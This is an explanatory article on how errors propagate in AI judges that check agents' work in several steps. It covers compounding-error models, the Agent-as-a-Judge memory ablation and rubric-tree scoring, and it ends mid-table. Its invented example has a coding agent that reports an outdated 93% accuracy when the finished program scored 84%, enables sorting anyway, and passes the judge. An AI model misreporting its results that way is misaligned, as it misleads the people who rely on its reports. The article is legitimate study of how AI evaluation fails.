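# Error propagation in multi-step verification by AI judges

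## How an AI judge checks work in steps, and how one mistake can reach the verdict

An AI judge is a language model that assesses a piece of work, often the output of another AI system, and returns a verdict: a score, a preference between two candidates, or a decision to accept or reject. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, filter training data and supply the reward signal in reinforcement learning, since human graders are slow and expensive and often disagree. Many judges now check work in steps, opening files and running programs before they decide. Error propagation occurs when a mistake in an early step changes what later steps do or conclude.

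### Judges that read and judges that investigate

In the simpler arrangement, the judge receives a fixed set of text and answers once. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under evaluation, C is the accompanying context (such as grading criteria or a reference answer), J is the judge and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can use only x, C and what the model learned in training.

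That is usually enough for a summary or a short essay. It is much less adequate when x is the log of a coding agent that reports passing all its tests, because the judge cannot run the tests. The missing evidence may be something in the outside world, such as a file, a database record or the result of running a program. It may also be a fact the model does not know, such as whether a dosage matches current prescribing information. In an earlier version of the survey, from January 2026, You and colleagues add that a judge tends to give coarse scores when it must rate every aspect of complex work in a single pass.

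An agentic judge is a language model that checks work over several steps, using tools or sub-checks, before it gives its verdict. The judges in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) are typical. Each receives the full record of another agent's actions, and tools to run code, query the database and inspect files in the environment that agent left behind. Each also has instructions to investigate before deciding.

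Under the definition in You et al., an agentic judge must perform at least one operation that obtains evidence, tests a specific claim, or reassesses a judgment using another check's findings, and something later must use the result. Calling a model several times is not enough. Running a test suite before scoring qualifies, even if a script always runs it in the same order. Taking the majority of ten overall scores does not qualify, even if the ten copies of the model have different personas, and neither does a plan whose checks nobody carries out. Later use is the important condition for error propagation, because a mistake in one step cannot spread if nothing uses that step's result.

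Evidence is mixed on whether investigation improves verdicts. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built for judges with access to the environment, reports that a simple agentic judge consistently outperformed judges that only read. On ready-made pairs of answers, where there is less to look up, You and colleagues found no uniform advantage. Most of the agentic judges they compared did worse on two benchmarks of such pairs than models trained to reason about the pairs without investigating.

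### The judging loop

The same survey gives the agentic process as a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

oₜ = Ω(aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

ŷ = g(sₙ)

Here sₜ is the evaluation state at step t, which includes everything the judge carries forward, such as the task, the results so far, its notes and any earlier decisions. The starting state s₀ holds the work and the initial context. The judge uses its policy π to choose an action aₜ based on the current state, such as opening a file, running a program or handing a sub-question to another model. The environment returns a result oₜ, and Ω stands for whatever produces that result. The update u adds the result to the state, and the loop repeats. After n steps (T in the survey's notation), g turns the final state into a verdict.

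In the last line of the loop, g computes the verdict from the state sₙ, not directly from the files or the database, so any false entry in the state becomes an input to g. The policy also uses the state, so a false entry can affect which checks the judge carries out. How much it can do so depends on the design. If a script fixes the sequence of checks in advance, an early error can distort the conclusions but cannot change which checks take place. If the judge picks each check based on earlier findings, the same error can lead it to skip the file that would have exposed the mistake, or to stop too soon.

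How a judge stores its findings also matters. Some systems carry the whole record forward, others condense it, and others keep items in a store and retrieve them when needed. A condensed note such as "accuracy 93%" no longer shows which file the number came from. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of agents doing ordinary tasks, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary can silently turn "not checked" into "verified". They recommend storing evidence with its source, version and uncertainty.

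### An invented example: the outdated results file

The following case is invented. A company asks an AI coding agent for a program that sorts customer emails into categories, and it sets three requirements:

1. The finished program puts at least 90% of the test emails in the right category.
2. The written report gives the finished program's accuracy correctly.
3. The settings file turns on automatic sorting only if the program meets requirement 1.

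The agent measured its program twice. On Monday an early version scored 93%, and the agent saved that figure in a results file in the main folder. On Wednesday the finished version scored 84%, and the agent saved that figure in a second file in a subfolder. It then wrote the report from Monday's file and turned sorting on. The work fails all three requirements.

An agentic judge now takes five steps.

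| Action | Result | What the judge adds to its state |
|---|---|---|
| a₀: list the files | Two results files, a report, a settings file | The list, correctly |
| a₁: open the results file in the main folder | 93% | "The finished program scores 93%" (false) |
| a₂: compare the score with requirement 1 | 93% is above 90% | "Requirement 1 met" (false) |
| a₃: open the report | The report gives 93% | "Requirement 2 met" (false) |
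| a₄: open the settings file | Sorting is on | "Requirement 3 met" (false) |

The judge concludes from s₅ that the work meets all three requirements, and accepts it. Each of the three decisions is a false pass, meaning that the judge accepts something that is wrong. If the two scores had been swapped and the report had been accurate, the same mistake would have produced three false fails, in which the judge rejects something that is right.

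Only a₁ introduced an error. Every later step is sound given what the state contained: ninety-three is more than ninety, the report does agree with the judge's note, and sorting may be on if requirement 1 holds. The check of the report looks like independent confirmation because two documents now show the same figure, but the agent copied it from one to the other. You et al. describe the general pattern, in which memory can preserve a mistake and the verdict may then appear well supported despite a failure in the evidence behind it. They use "upstream lock-in" for a related risk in judging pipelines where each stage works on the previous stage's output, so that a flawed rubric or a bad extraction constrains every later judgment.

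An early error, meaning one that enters the state before later steps use it, can be a false assumption about the environment, a misread result or a wrong intermediate verdict. The judge's belief that Monday's file described the finished program is such a false assumption. The judge read the number correctly, so opening the file again would give the same number. Only other evidence, such as the file's date or the existence of the second file, can expose the mistake.

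The judge can also open the right file and misread the result. Suppose Wednesday's file lists 94% on the training emails and 84% on the test emails, and the judge copies down 94% when it needed the test result. Rereading the file may be enough to catch this mistake, because the correct figure is there.

An intermediate verdict is a decision on one requirement or sub-question before the final verdict. It can be wrong even when the judge has misread nothing. For example, the judge might note 84% correctly and still mark requirement 1 as met. The fix is then to compare the number with the requirement again. In the original example, the verdict on requirement 1 was wrong only because the state gave the accuracy as 93%. Correcting the verdict alone would achieve little, because a judge that reconsiders requirement 1 will reach the same decision as long as the state contains that figure.

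Wang and colleagues use similar categories to classify the origins of failure in ordinary agent runs: the agent misread or dropped an observation, chose badly despite adequate information, or asserted a fact it had not observed. The fit is loose, because the judge in the example did observe something real but was wrong about what the observation described.

Some early errors never affect the verdict. If the finished program had also scored 93%, the judge would still have opened the wrong file, and all its decisions would have been right. If it had noted the wrong date for the report, no later step would have used the date. Or suppose there is a fourth requirement, that the program runs without crashing, and the judge finds that it crashes. If the company accepts only work that meets every requirement, the final verdict is a correct rejection with three false passes underneath it. (An engineer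 who used the judge's list to decide what to fix would still be misled.)

Terms from dependable computing help distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues use "fault" for a candidate cause, "error" for a deviation in the state and "failure" for a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. In the example, choosing a file without checking its date is the fault, the false 93% is the error, and accepting the bad work is the failure. An evaluation that scores only final verdicts counts failures but misses errors that did not change the verdict.

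### Compounding without correction

Compounding is the rise in the chance of a wrong outcome as the number of steps grows. In the simplest model, each step is right with probability p, steps succeed or fail independently, and the judge never corrects itself. The probability that all n steps are right is then pⁿ. A judge that is right 98% of the time at each step has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, the chance is 61%.

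The calculation also runs the other way. Setting pⁿ equal to a target probability s (here a success rate, not a state) and taking logarithms gives the number of steps that a run survives with that probability:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula for language models that carry out long tasks. At p = 0.98, a run has an even chance of staying free of error for about 34 steps. At p = 0.99, the length is about 69 steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles it. The paper stresses that small gains in accuracy per step produce large gains in the length of an error-free run. But a user who wants 90% confidence that a judge has made no errors can let it take only five steps at p = 0.98.

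Sinha and colleagues say they are simplifying by assuming constant, independent accuracy and no self-correction, and they offer the result as an illustration. Wang and colleagues likewise treat pⁿ only as a baseline. An agent may recover from an error and still succeed. Dependence between steps can also move the true figure well above or below pⁿ. For example, if mistakes cluster in a few hard cases, more runs are error-free than the formula predicts.

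### Adding recovery

A judge can sometimes recover. It may recheck an earlier finding, or come across evidence that contradicts it. The smallest model that allows for this has two conditions, a clean state and a corrupted one. At each step an error corrupts a clean state with probability e, and a repair restores a corrupted state with probability r. Let cₙ be the corrupted share after n steps, that is, the proportion of many similar runs whose state is corrupted at that point. Then

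cₙ₊₁ = cₙ(1 − r) + (1 − cₙ)e

The first term counts the corrupted runs that stay corrupted, and the second counts the clean runs that go wrong. The share stops changing when as many runs go wrong as recover, which happens at e/(e + r). Its distance from that level shrinks by the factor 1 − e − r at every step. For runs that start clean, this gives

cₙ = e/(e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ]

With r = 0 the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is the earlier model with p = 1 − e. The table gives the corrupted share for an error rate of 2% per step.

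| Repair probability r | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 17% | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 12% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

With a repair probability of only 0.10, an error survives for ten steps on average before the judge removes it. That is still enough to hold the corrupted share to about 17% after 50 steps, against 64% with no repair. By then the share has stopped growing, and it covers nine tenths of the way to its final level by step 18. In this model, 64% of runs pick up at least one error by step 50 whatever the value of r, but repair reduces how many still carry an error at the verdict.

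Presumably, r differs between kinds of error. A judge that habitually rereads results could have a fairly high r for misread numbers but an r near zero for a false assumption like the one about Monday's file.

The plateau also requires that every corrupted state remain repairable. Wang and colleagues use a model with a third condition, irreversible failure, which a contaminated run enters with probability b per step. Setting b to zero gives the two-state model. With b above zero there is no plateau, because every contaminated step risks permanent failure. For a judge, such a failure could be overwriting the file that held the evidence, or issuing the verdict. With an error rate of 3% and b = 5%, raising the recovery probability r from 0 to 0.25 still lifts the share of runs that have not failed irreversibly by step 100 from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Wang and colleagues chose these parameters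 for illustration and did not measure them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) estimates such quantities from data, fitting models of this family to recorded agent runs to calculate the chance of success within a given number of steps.

### The assumptions

Both models hold the rates constant from the first step to the last. Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate as a baseline for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), but later withdrew it in favour of a declining rate. However, Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that how the failure rate changes within a task cannot be determined from curves of success against task length. Step-level measurements suggest that failures become more common as a run goes on. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.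 Sinha and colleagues found that errors in a model's own history make further errors more likely, though models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this effect.

In the two-state model, errors also affect one another only through the state, which is either clean or corrupted. One error counts the same as five, and a repair removes all of them at once. The invented example shows why this is optimistic. If the judge reopened the results files after a₄ and corrected requirement 1, requirements 2 and 3 would stay marked as met until the judge went back to them too, so a late repair has more to undo than an early one.

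Finally, treating the corrupted share as the rate of wrong verdicts assumes that every corrupted state changes the verdict. If only half of them do, the 17% in the table becomes about 8% wrong verdicts from this source. Neither model covers a judge that reaches the end with an uncorrupted state and then draws the wrong conclusion from it.

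## Agent-as-a-Judge on software projects: what happened when the judge remembered its earlier verdicts

Much of the worry that an AI judge will build on its own mistakes goes back to one experiment from October 2024. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built an agentic judge for software projects and tried giving it a memory of its earlier verdicts. Its agreement with human experts fell slightly, and they left the memory out of the final design. The paper appeared at ICML in 2025, and the claim that memory caused a "chain of errors" has spread with it, but the published numbers are too limited to support that claim.

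### The projects and their requirements

The judge assessed work on DevAI, a benchmark that Zhuge and colleagues created for the purpose. It has 55 small AI development tasks, such as forecasting shop sales or recognising emotion in recorded speech. Each task comes with a request in plain language and a list of yes-or-no requirements, with 365 requirements across the benchmark. Many requirements depend on earlier ones, and these dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that they never loop back.

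The speech task has seven requirements, which in shortened form are:

- R0: the program loads the speech dataset.
- R1: it removes noise from the audio and normalises it.
- R2: it extracts a standard set of audio features.
- R3: the project contains the neural network that the user asked for.
- R4: the recognition accuracy is in a results file.
- R5: there is a chart of which emotions the network confuses.
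- R6: users can upload audio through a local interface.

R2 depends on R0 and R1, while R4, R5 and R6 all depend on R2.

Three open-source coding agents (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands), all running on GPT-4o, attempted every task, with a 30-minute limit on each. Three experts, all authors of the paper, decided which requirements each project met. They first judged alone, and any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. They debated these cases until they reached a consensus, and Zhuge and colleagues scored the AI judge by the percentage of its verdicts that matched the consensus.

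All three experts reported that they had assessed each requirement separately from its prerequisites. If a requirement failed only because an earlier one had failed, one expert imagined a minimal working version of the earlier part and judged the later part on that basis. This convention matters for the memory result.

### Where a wrong file choice would go

The first design of the judge had eight modules:

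| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Graph | Maps the project's files, code and dependencies |
| Locate | Picks the files that a requirement refers to |
| Read | Opens those files, including images and documents |
| Search | Finds code snippets related to the requirement |
| Retrieve | Extracts relevant passages from the log of the coding agent's run |
| Ask | Decides from the collected evidence whether the project meets the requirement |
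| Memory | Stores earlier judgments for use in later ones |
| Planning | Chooses the next actions |

Locate is an obvious place for an early error. Its prompt contains the requirement and the structure of the project folder, and it returns at most five file paths. In an invented example, a coding agent has done the whole speech task correctly, but for R1, locate returns the file with the neural network instead of the one with the audio processing. Read then opens the wrong file and reports its contents accurately. Ask finds no noise removal there and returns "unsatisfied", which is a false fail. Ask is unlikely to detect the mistake, because it works from the evidence the other modules have collected.

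Without memory, the false verdict on R1 doesn't affect later verdicts. When the judge moves to R2, locate starts again from the folder structure and may well find the right file. With memory, the evidence for R2 includes the earlier judgments alongside the file contents. The model may then decide that the audio features are also bad, because the audio was supposedly never cleaned, and apply the same reasoning to R4, R5 and R6. With planning, the wrong verdict could also affect which files the judge opens next.

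A mistake in the graph module could affect several requirements even without memory, since the module maps the whole project. But the locate module's task is fairly easy on DevAI. Many requirements give the exact path where a file should be, so the judge seldom has to choose between two plausible results files.

### The ablation

An ablation measures what each part of a system contributes by adding or removing parts. Zhuge and colleagues added the modules one at a time and measured agreement with the human consensus on OpenHands's projects. The verdict counts below come from converting their percentages. (The percentages fit whole numbers out of 366, one more than the stated 365 requirements, which makes no practical difference.)

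| Module added | Agreement | Matching verdicts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 65.03% | 238 | |
| Graph | 75.95% | 278 | +40 |
| Read | 82.24% | 301 | +23 |
| Locate | 90.44% | 331 | +30 |
| Search (then removed) | 86.06% | 315 | −16 |
| Retrieve | 90.16% | 330 | −1 from locate |
| Planning | 88.52% | 324 | −6 |
| Memory | 87.97% | 322 | −2 |

The large gains came from modules that gave the model the right files. Search made the results worse. Zhuge and colleagues suspected that it was returning irrelevant code, so they tried two other search methods. Agreement stayed between 85.5% and 87.7%, and they concluded that the projects were too small for search to help. They report no similar follow-up for memory.

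The fall from 88.52% to 87.97% is a net loss of about two verdicts. Zhuge and colleagues report no repeated runs, so their results don't show how many verdicts would change between two runs of the same judge. If memory changed the correctness of exactly two verdicts, and each change was as likely to help as to hurt, both would be for the worse one time in four. If it changed more than two, a net loss of at least two would be even more likely by chance. Repeated runs would have been affordable, since a full evaluation with the AI judge cost about $31 in model calls, while the human evaluation took 86.5 hours of expert time.

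Two verdicts are also few compared with the uncertainty in the reference. On OpenHands's projects, a majority vote of the experts' original verdicts differed from their later consensus on almost 6% of the requirements, or about 21 verdicts.

The order of the stages also makes the memory result harder to interpret. Zhuge and colleagues dropped a module before continuing if it caused a significant fall in agreement. They say planning brought no noticeable improvement, which suggests it was still in place when they added memory. They also call planning unstable and suspect that it made the evidence inconsistent. So memory appears to have been tested on a judge that was already noisier than the one they finally recommended, which uses only ask, graph, read, locate and retrieve. The table doesn't show how memory would have affected that five-module judge.

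"Agent-as-a-Judge" also doesn't report the effect of memory on projects by the other two coding agents. The effect could easily differ by agent. Retrieve, for example, made almost no difference on OpenHands's projects but raised agreement on GPT-Pilot's from 83.88% to 86.61%.

### Two explanations for the memory result

In the main text of their paper, Zhuge and colleagues write that memory "proved detrimental", because errors in previous judgments could lead to "a chain of errors". In the appendix, which has the measurements, they write only that they "saw no improvement", and they offer a different explanation. They suspect that once the judge had found one requirement met, it became too ready to pass later ones, even those the project did not fully meet.

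These are separate mechanisms. A chain of errors begins with a wrong verdict. The bias described in the appendix needs no wrong verdict at all, because a correct pass on R0 could make the judge too generous about R1. That would still be a fault in the judge, but not error propagation. The two mechanisms lead to different expectations about what a stored verdict does to later ones:

| Stored verdict | If errors form a chain | If passes encourage passes |
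|---|---|---|
| Correct pass | No harm | More false passes |
| False pass | More false passes | More false passes |
| Correct fail | No harm | Little effect |
| False fail | More false fails | Little effect |

A judge that rechecks its earlier verdicts could break a chain of errors, but it would not remove the bias created by a correct pass, because rechecking would only confirm that verdict. Hiding earlier verdicts from the judge would fix both problems.

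A third possibility, which Zhuge and colleagues do not discuss, is that the judge and the human experts applied slightly different criteria. The experts deliberately ignored prerequisites, so an expert looking at R4 in isolation might have passed it. A judge that has a record of the dataset never loading might reasonably fail R4 because the accuracy figure is worthless. That would count as a disagreement even though the judge had not misjudged anything.

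### What a test of propagation would need

To show that one wrong verdict leads to another, the experiment would at least have to report individual verdicts with and without memory, including what happened after each wrong one. A rise in errors after a wrong verdict would still not be enough, because a project with a confusing folder structure can produce several wrong verdicts without any of them influencing another. Comparing the same requirement in the same project with memory on and off would remove most of this problem, if each condition ran several times.

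Changing the stored verdict directly would be better still. An experimenter could reverse one verdict in the judge's memory, leave the project's files alone and run the remaining checks. Repeating this for all four rows of the table above would distinguish a chain of errors from a general bias towards passing. The experiment would also need human labels that state how to treat a requirement whose prerequisite has failed. *Grounded but Not Immune* reports a similar experiment, in which the false verdict comes from outside the judge.

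The existing ablation shows that memory did not cause widespread damage on balance, at least on these projects. With planning but no memory, the judge gave about 42 wrong verdicts. If each had led to just one more once memory was added, agreement would have dropped to about 77%, but it dropped only to 88%. Weak propagation remains possible. Stronger propagation is also possible if correct memories offset it elsewhere, because a net figure cannot distinguish this from no effect.

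### One mistake under two scoring rules

Even when the judge has no memory, a single wrong verdict can spread through DevAI's results because one of the benchmark's two scores counts a requirement only if the project also meets its prerequisites. The other score counts every requirement separately. Zhuge and colleagues report both as the share of requirements met, then measure the absolute difference, in percentage points, between the AI judge's score and the human consensus score.

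The table gives these figures for the judge without planning or memory. In the rows marked "with log", the judge could also use a record of the coding agent's run. In the other rows, it saw only the finished project.

| Coding agent | Separate: humans | Separate: judge | Difference | With prerequisites: humans | With prerequisites: judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22.13% | 25.40% | 3.26 | 6.55% | 5.73% | 0.81 |
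| GPT-Pilot | 44.80% | 53.00% | 8.20 | 28.96% | 39.89% | 10.93 |
| OpenHands | 42.89% | 42.62% | 0.27 | 28.68% | 26.50% | 2.17 |
| MetaGPT, with log | 22.13% | 23.49% | 1.35 | 6.55% | 6.01% | 0.54 |
| GPT-Pilot, with log | 44.80% | 46.44% | 1.64 | 28.96% | 30.60% | 1.64 |
| OpenHands, with log | 42.89% | 43.44% | 0.54 | 28.68% | 28.14% | 0.53 |

Without the log, requiring prerequisites to be met increases the judge's deviation from the humans for GPT-Pilot and OpenHands but reduces it for MetaGPT. The speech task shows how the rule can have either effect, if it applies to every step in each chain of dependencies.

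Suppose a project meets every requirement except R1, the noise removal. It meets six of seven requirements when each is counted separately. When prerequisites count too, it meets only R0 and R3, because the other four depend on R1 directly or through R2. If the judge wrongly passes R1, the project scores seven out of seven under both rules. That one mistake raises the score by 14 percentage points when requirements are counted separately and by 71 points when prerequisites count too.

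Now suppose the project never loads the dataset. The judge correctly fails R0 but then makes one mistake, a false pass on the chart in R5. This again adds 14 points to the separate score. It adds nothing to the score with prerequisites, because R5 depends on R2, which depends on R0. The deviation shrinks from 14 points to zero, although the judge is no more accurate than before.

The published figures also make it possible to estimate how many of the judge's errors were false passes and how many were false fails. The agreement rate gives the total number of wrong verdicts, and the difference between the judge's and the humans' separate scores gives the surplus of false passes over false fails. For GPT-Pilot without the log, this gives about 45 false passes and 15 false fails. The surplus of about 30 passes became about 40 once prerequisites counted, so many of the false passes must have been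 on prerequisites, which allowed other requirements to count as well. The judge also credited GPT-Pilot with three complete tasks, while the humans found only one.

The judge gave MetaGPT about 27 false passes and 15 false fails. Yet when a requirement counted only if its prerequisites were also met, the judge's score for MetaGPT was slightly below the humans' score. By the human count, MetaGPT met few requirements along with all their prerequisites, so most of the false passes didn't raise the score. False fails among those few requirements and their prerequisites lowered it slightly more than the false passes raised it.

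A small deviation can hide many errors. For OpenHands, the judge was off by only 0.27 points because roughly 17 false passes and 18 false fails nearly cancelled out. When prerequisites count, these errors no longer cancel, and the judge's score is about two points too low.

The scoring rule spreads errors after the judge has given its verdicts, even if the judge never used a wrong verdict in its later reasoning. The same can happen with a tree-shaped rubric. A developer who sees a large error in a dependency-adjusted score therefore cannot infer that earlier wrong verdicts misled the judge. Removing the memory would not help with this problem, but improving accuracy on the early requirements would.

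### Later accounts of the result, and a judge without access to its earlier verdicts

Later descriptions of the memory result vary a good deal in how strongly they state it. *Where agent evals are going*, a post by Arize, which sells evaluation software, presents the explanation as a finding. It says memory made the judge less accurate because one early mistake "propagated through every later decision that referenced it". Zhuge and colleagues published no measurement of this propagation. The post is right that the recommended judge gathered fresh evidence for each requirement.

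In the January 2026 version of their survey of agentic judges, You and colleagues listed the system as a positive example of memory because it records step-level feedback and can therefore look beyond final outputs. They did not mention the ablation there. In the later version, they call the system a cautionary example, citing "limited benefit and possible error propagation." The evidence shows little more than that error propagation is possible. You and colleagues also find that most agentic judges keep only a short record within a single run and that few reuse findings from one case to the next.

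Some designs avoid the issue by never showing the judge its earlier verdicts. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) used this design for a dataset of AI judgments about agents that handle customer service requests or write data-science code. For every step in which the agent's model produced an output, a judge received the output and the information the agent had at that point, then wrote a short critique and decided whether the step contained an error. It did not see the agent's later steps or its own verdicts on earlier ones. These judges only read, so they are not agentic.

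Pisupati and colleagues said they chose this design to reproduce the conditions of live use, where a judge must comment on a step with only the context available at the time. They did not give stopping error propagation as their reason. They add that the design keeps the structure needed to train guardrail judges, which check an agent's behaviour as it works, and process reward models, which score individual steps to provide a training signal. This rationale explains why the judge cannot see later steps better than it explains why the judge cannot see earlier verdicts, since a live judge could keep those.

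Human annotators then reviewed the errors the judges had flagged. They agreed with the strongest judge on the location of about 88% of the errors it flagged, and on the reasoning for about 65%. The judges were not compared with one that could see its earlier verdicts, so these figures cannot show whether isolation helped. The figures also leave out most false passes, because the annotators reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged something and did not search the unflagged steps for missed errors.

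A judge that cannot see its previous verdicts can still repeat an error. If it misunderstands a shop's returns policy, it may misunderstand it in the same way at every step. It also reads the agent's history and may accept a false statement the agent made earlier. And because it cannot see its previous verdicts, it cannot withdraw one. In one of the coding runs, a judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step too early. The annotators, who could see the whole run, rejected the flag.

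## Rubric trees and dependency graphs: how one wrong check changes a whole score

One wrong verdict can change a whole score even if it causes no errors in later checks, as with DevAI's prerequisite score. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark from Ohio State University and Amazon, uses a more elaborate scoring rule of this kind. It tests AI systems that search the web and write an answer with citations.

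### How a rubric tree turns checks into a score

The benchmark has 130 tasks, such as making a furniture shopping list within a budget, and each task has its own rubric tree. The leaves are yes-or-no checks, and the nodes above them combine the results. The average tree has 34 leaves and the largest has 357. A language model drafted the judging script for each task and people corrected it in two rounds, so the judge follows a fixed plan rather than choosing its own checks.

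The script uses two tools, both running on OpenAI's o4-mini. The Extractor pulls structured information, such as product names, prices and links, from the answer. The Verifier then judges claims one at a time. Some claims need only a comparison, such as whether two names match. For a claim with a citation, the Verifier receives the text and screenshots of the cited page and judges whether the page supports the claim. If the page is irrelevant or inaccessible, the claim fails.

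Each leaf scores 0 or 1, and each node is either critical or non-critical to its parent. The score s(v) of a parent node v follows three rules:

- s(v) = 0 if any critical child scores below 1.
- s(v) = the average score of the non-critical children, if every critical child scores 1 and there is at least one non-critical child.
- s(v) = 1 if all the children are critical and all score 1.

Critical children determine whether the parent can get a score above zero, but they aren't included in the average. A parent can also be sequential, which means that its children are evaluated in order and a failure stops the evaluation of those that follow. For example, if the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, there is no point in checking the address if the paper is wrong.

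Suppose the furniture task asks for five items. The root has a critical check on the total price and five non-critical nodes, one per item. Each item node has four critical checks. The table shows how one wrong check changes the score when all five items are right.

| Answer | Judge's only mistake | Correct score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within budget | Fails one check on the wardrobe | 1 | 0.8 |
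| Within budget | Fails the budget check | 1 | 0 |
| Over budget | Passes the budget check | 0 | 1 |
| Over budget | Fails one check on the wardrobe | 0 | 0 |

The difference in damage comes entirely from where the mistake sits in the tree.

To save time and money, the script by default also skips any check that a critical failure has already made irrelevant. After a false fail on the budget, the judge may never check the furniture. A reviewer would then see a score of zero, one failed check and no results for the items, whereas a full evaluation would also have shown twenty passes.

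*CAP* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, uses the same rule. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, adapts it to give more proportional credit. In *SaaSBench* (2026), where coding agents build business software, checks with a failed prerequisite don't run and count as zero. An agent that never starts the application earns nothing for the features that depend on it, which seems fair. If the judge model's service is unavailable, the affected checks are left out of the score, so the agent isn't penalized for the outage. But if the judge wrongly gives a prerequisite zero, the checks that depend on it also count as zero.

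Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view of dependent checks in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They found that when criteria overlap, an agent loses points several times for one early error, and they designed their rubrics to prevent this. They also report separately whether the user's goal was achieved. Dependent checks suit a user who needs working software, since features are of little use in an application that won't start. A developer may instead want to know how well the agent handled each part, which separate criteria show. Separate criteria also limit the damage from a judge's mistake, because a wrong verdict on one cannot remove credit for the rest.

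### How often the leaf checks were wrong

*Mind2Web 2* tested its judges on 15 randomly chosen tasks, with two answers per task and 720 leaf checks in total. It excluded answers that had failed completely. A human evaluator who knew the tasks but had not worked on the judges scored every leaf, with the skipping turned off. The evaluator and the judge disagreed on 35 leaves. The evaluator reviewed these with an experienced developer of the judges, and they concluded that the evaluator had been wrong on 27.

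Eight disagreements remained. In three, the Verifier had been too strict or too lenient. In four, the evidence was in a collapsed section of a web page that the automated retrieval could not reach. In the last, two sources gave different years, and the team did not count it as a judge error. That leaves seven errors in 720 checks, so 99.03% of the checks were correct.

This is a good result for single checks, and better than the human's first attempt, but the review covered only disagreements, so it could not find mistakes that the human and the judge both made. The developer who did the review was also not neutral. More importantly for the final score, the published results do not show how many of the 30 answers would have received a different total because of the seven errors.

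An answer gets full marks only if every leaf passes, whichever nodes are critical. If each check wrongly failed good work 0.97% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect answer would get full marks 72% of the time on a task with 34 leaves and only 3% of the time on one with 357. The sample is small, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2%, which would put the chance of full marks on the 34-leaf task anywhere from 88% to 50%. Some of the seven errors may have been false passes, and mistakes may cluster in a few answers. Either would make these estimates too pessimistic.

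### Twenty checks under three scoring rules

If a rubric has 20 checks that must all pass, and each wrongly fails good work 3% of the time, the judge accepts a perfect answer with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54%. If the answer has one defect, and the relevant check misses it 10% of the time, the judge accepts the answer only when it misses the defect and makes no mistake on the other 19 checks. This happens with probability 0.10 × 0.97¹⁹, or about 6%.

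So the rule rejects much of the good work but lets little bad work through. This may suit a developer who is filtering training data and has plenty of examples. It is less suitable for measuring an agent's success rate, because an agent that never fails would score 54%.

Partial credit changes the average score. The table compares the all-or-nothing rule with two rules that give partial credit. One groups the 20 checks into five items with four critical checks each, as in the furniture task without its budget check. The other takes a plain average of all 20 checks.

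| Scoring rule | Perfect answer: correct score | Perfect answer: average from judge | One defect: correct score | One defect: average from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 must pass | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Five items of four checks | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Plain average | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The chance of full marks is still 54% and 6% in every row, so partial credit doesn't change a success rate that counts only perfect scores. It also barely helps tell the two answers apart. With a plain average, the judge's scores for a perfect answer vary much less, but the flawed answer's mean score is only about 0.04 lower. Under all three rules, the gap between the two mean scores is roughly one standard deviation of the perfect answer's score.

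If the checks instead run in sequence and the first failure ends the evaluation, a perfect answer scores 0.74 on average. A false fail on the last check lowers the score by 0.05, but one on the first check lowers it to 0.

The error rates in this example are realistic for current models. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labelled checks. The models only read the material and did not investigate. The study measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met requirements that a judge passes and the share of unmet requirements that it fails. The highest scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of coding agents. A judge with a 3% false-fail rate and a 10% false-pass rate would score 93.5%.

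Some rubrics are much longer than 20 checks. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied investment-banking tasks with a median of 104 criteria each. Its agentic judge, Gandalf, scored an F1 of 0.864 at finding unmet criteria when it ran on Gemini 3 Flash. (F1 combines the share of unmet criteria that a judge finds with the share of its fails that are correct.) About a third of the criteria were unmet, so if false passes and false fails were about equally common, roughly 9% of the verdicts were wrong, or nine or ten on a typical rubric. At this error rate, requiring every criterion to pass would reject practically all perfect work, which is a good reason to use weighted points, as the banking rubrics do.

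### When several checks use the same extraction

The calculations so far assume that checks fail independently, but in *Mind2Web 2* several checks often use the same output from the Extractor. One published script is for a task about the change that first added support for the LLaVA model to a code library. The answer must give the change's ID, date and contributors, with links. Five leaf checks use the ID, date and source links from a single extraction.

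The check that an ID is present also requires at least one source link. If the Extractor misses the links in a perfect answer, this check fails. The checks on the date and the contributors come later in sequential parts of the tree, so the judge skips them and the answer scores zero. The extraction error reaches the ID check through the evaluation state, and the scoring rule then extends its effect to the rest of the answer.

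The effect of shared errors depends on the answer. Take the 20 checks again, keep the false-fail rate at 3% per check, and suppose that all the errors come from extraction:

| Source of the false fails | Perfect answers accepted if all 20 must pass |
|---|---|
| Each check fails independently | 54% |
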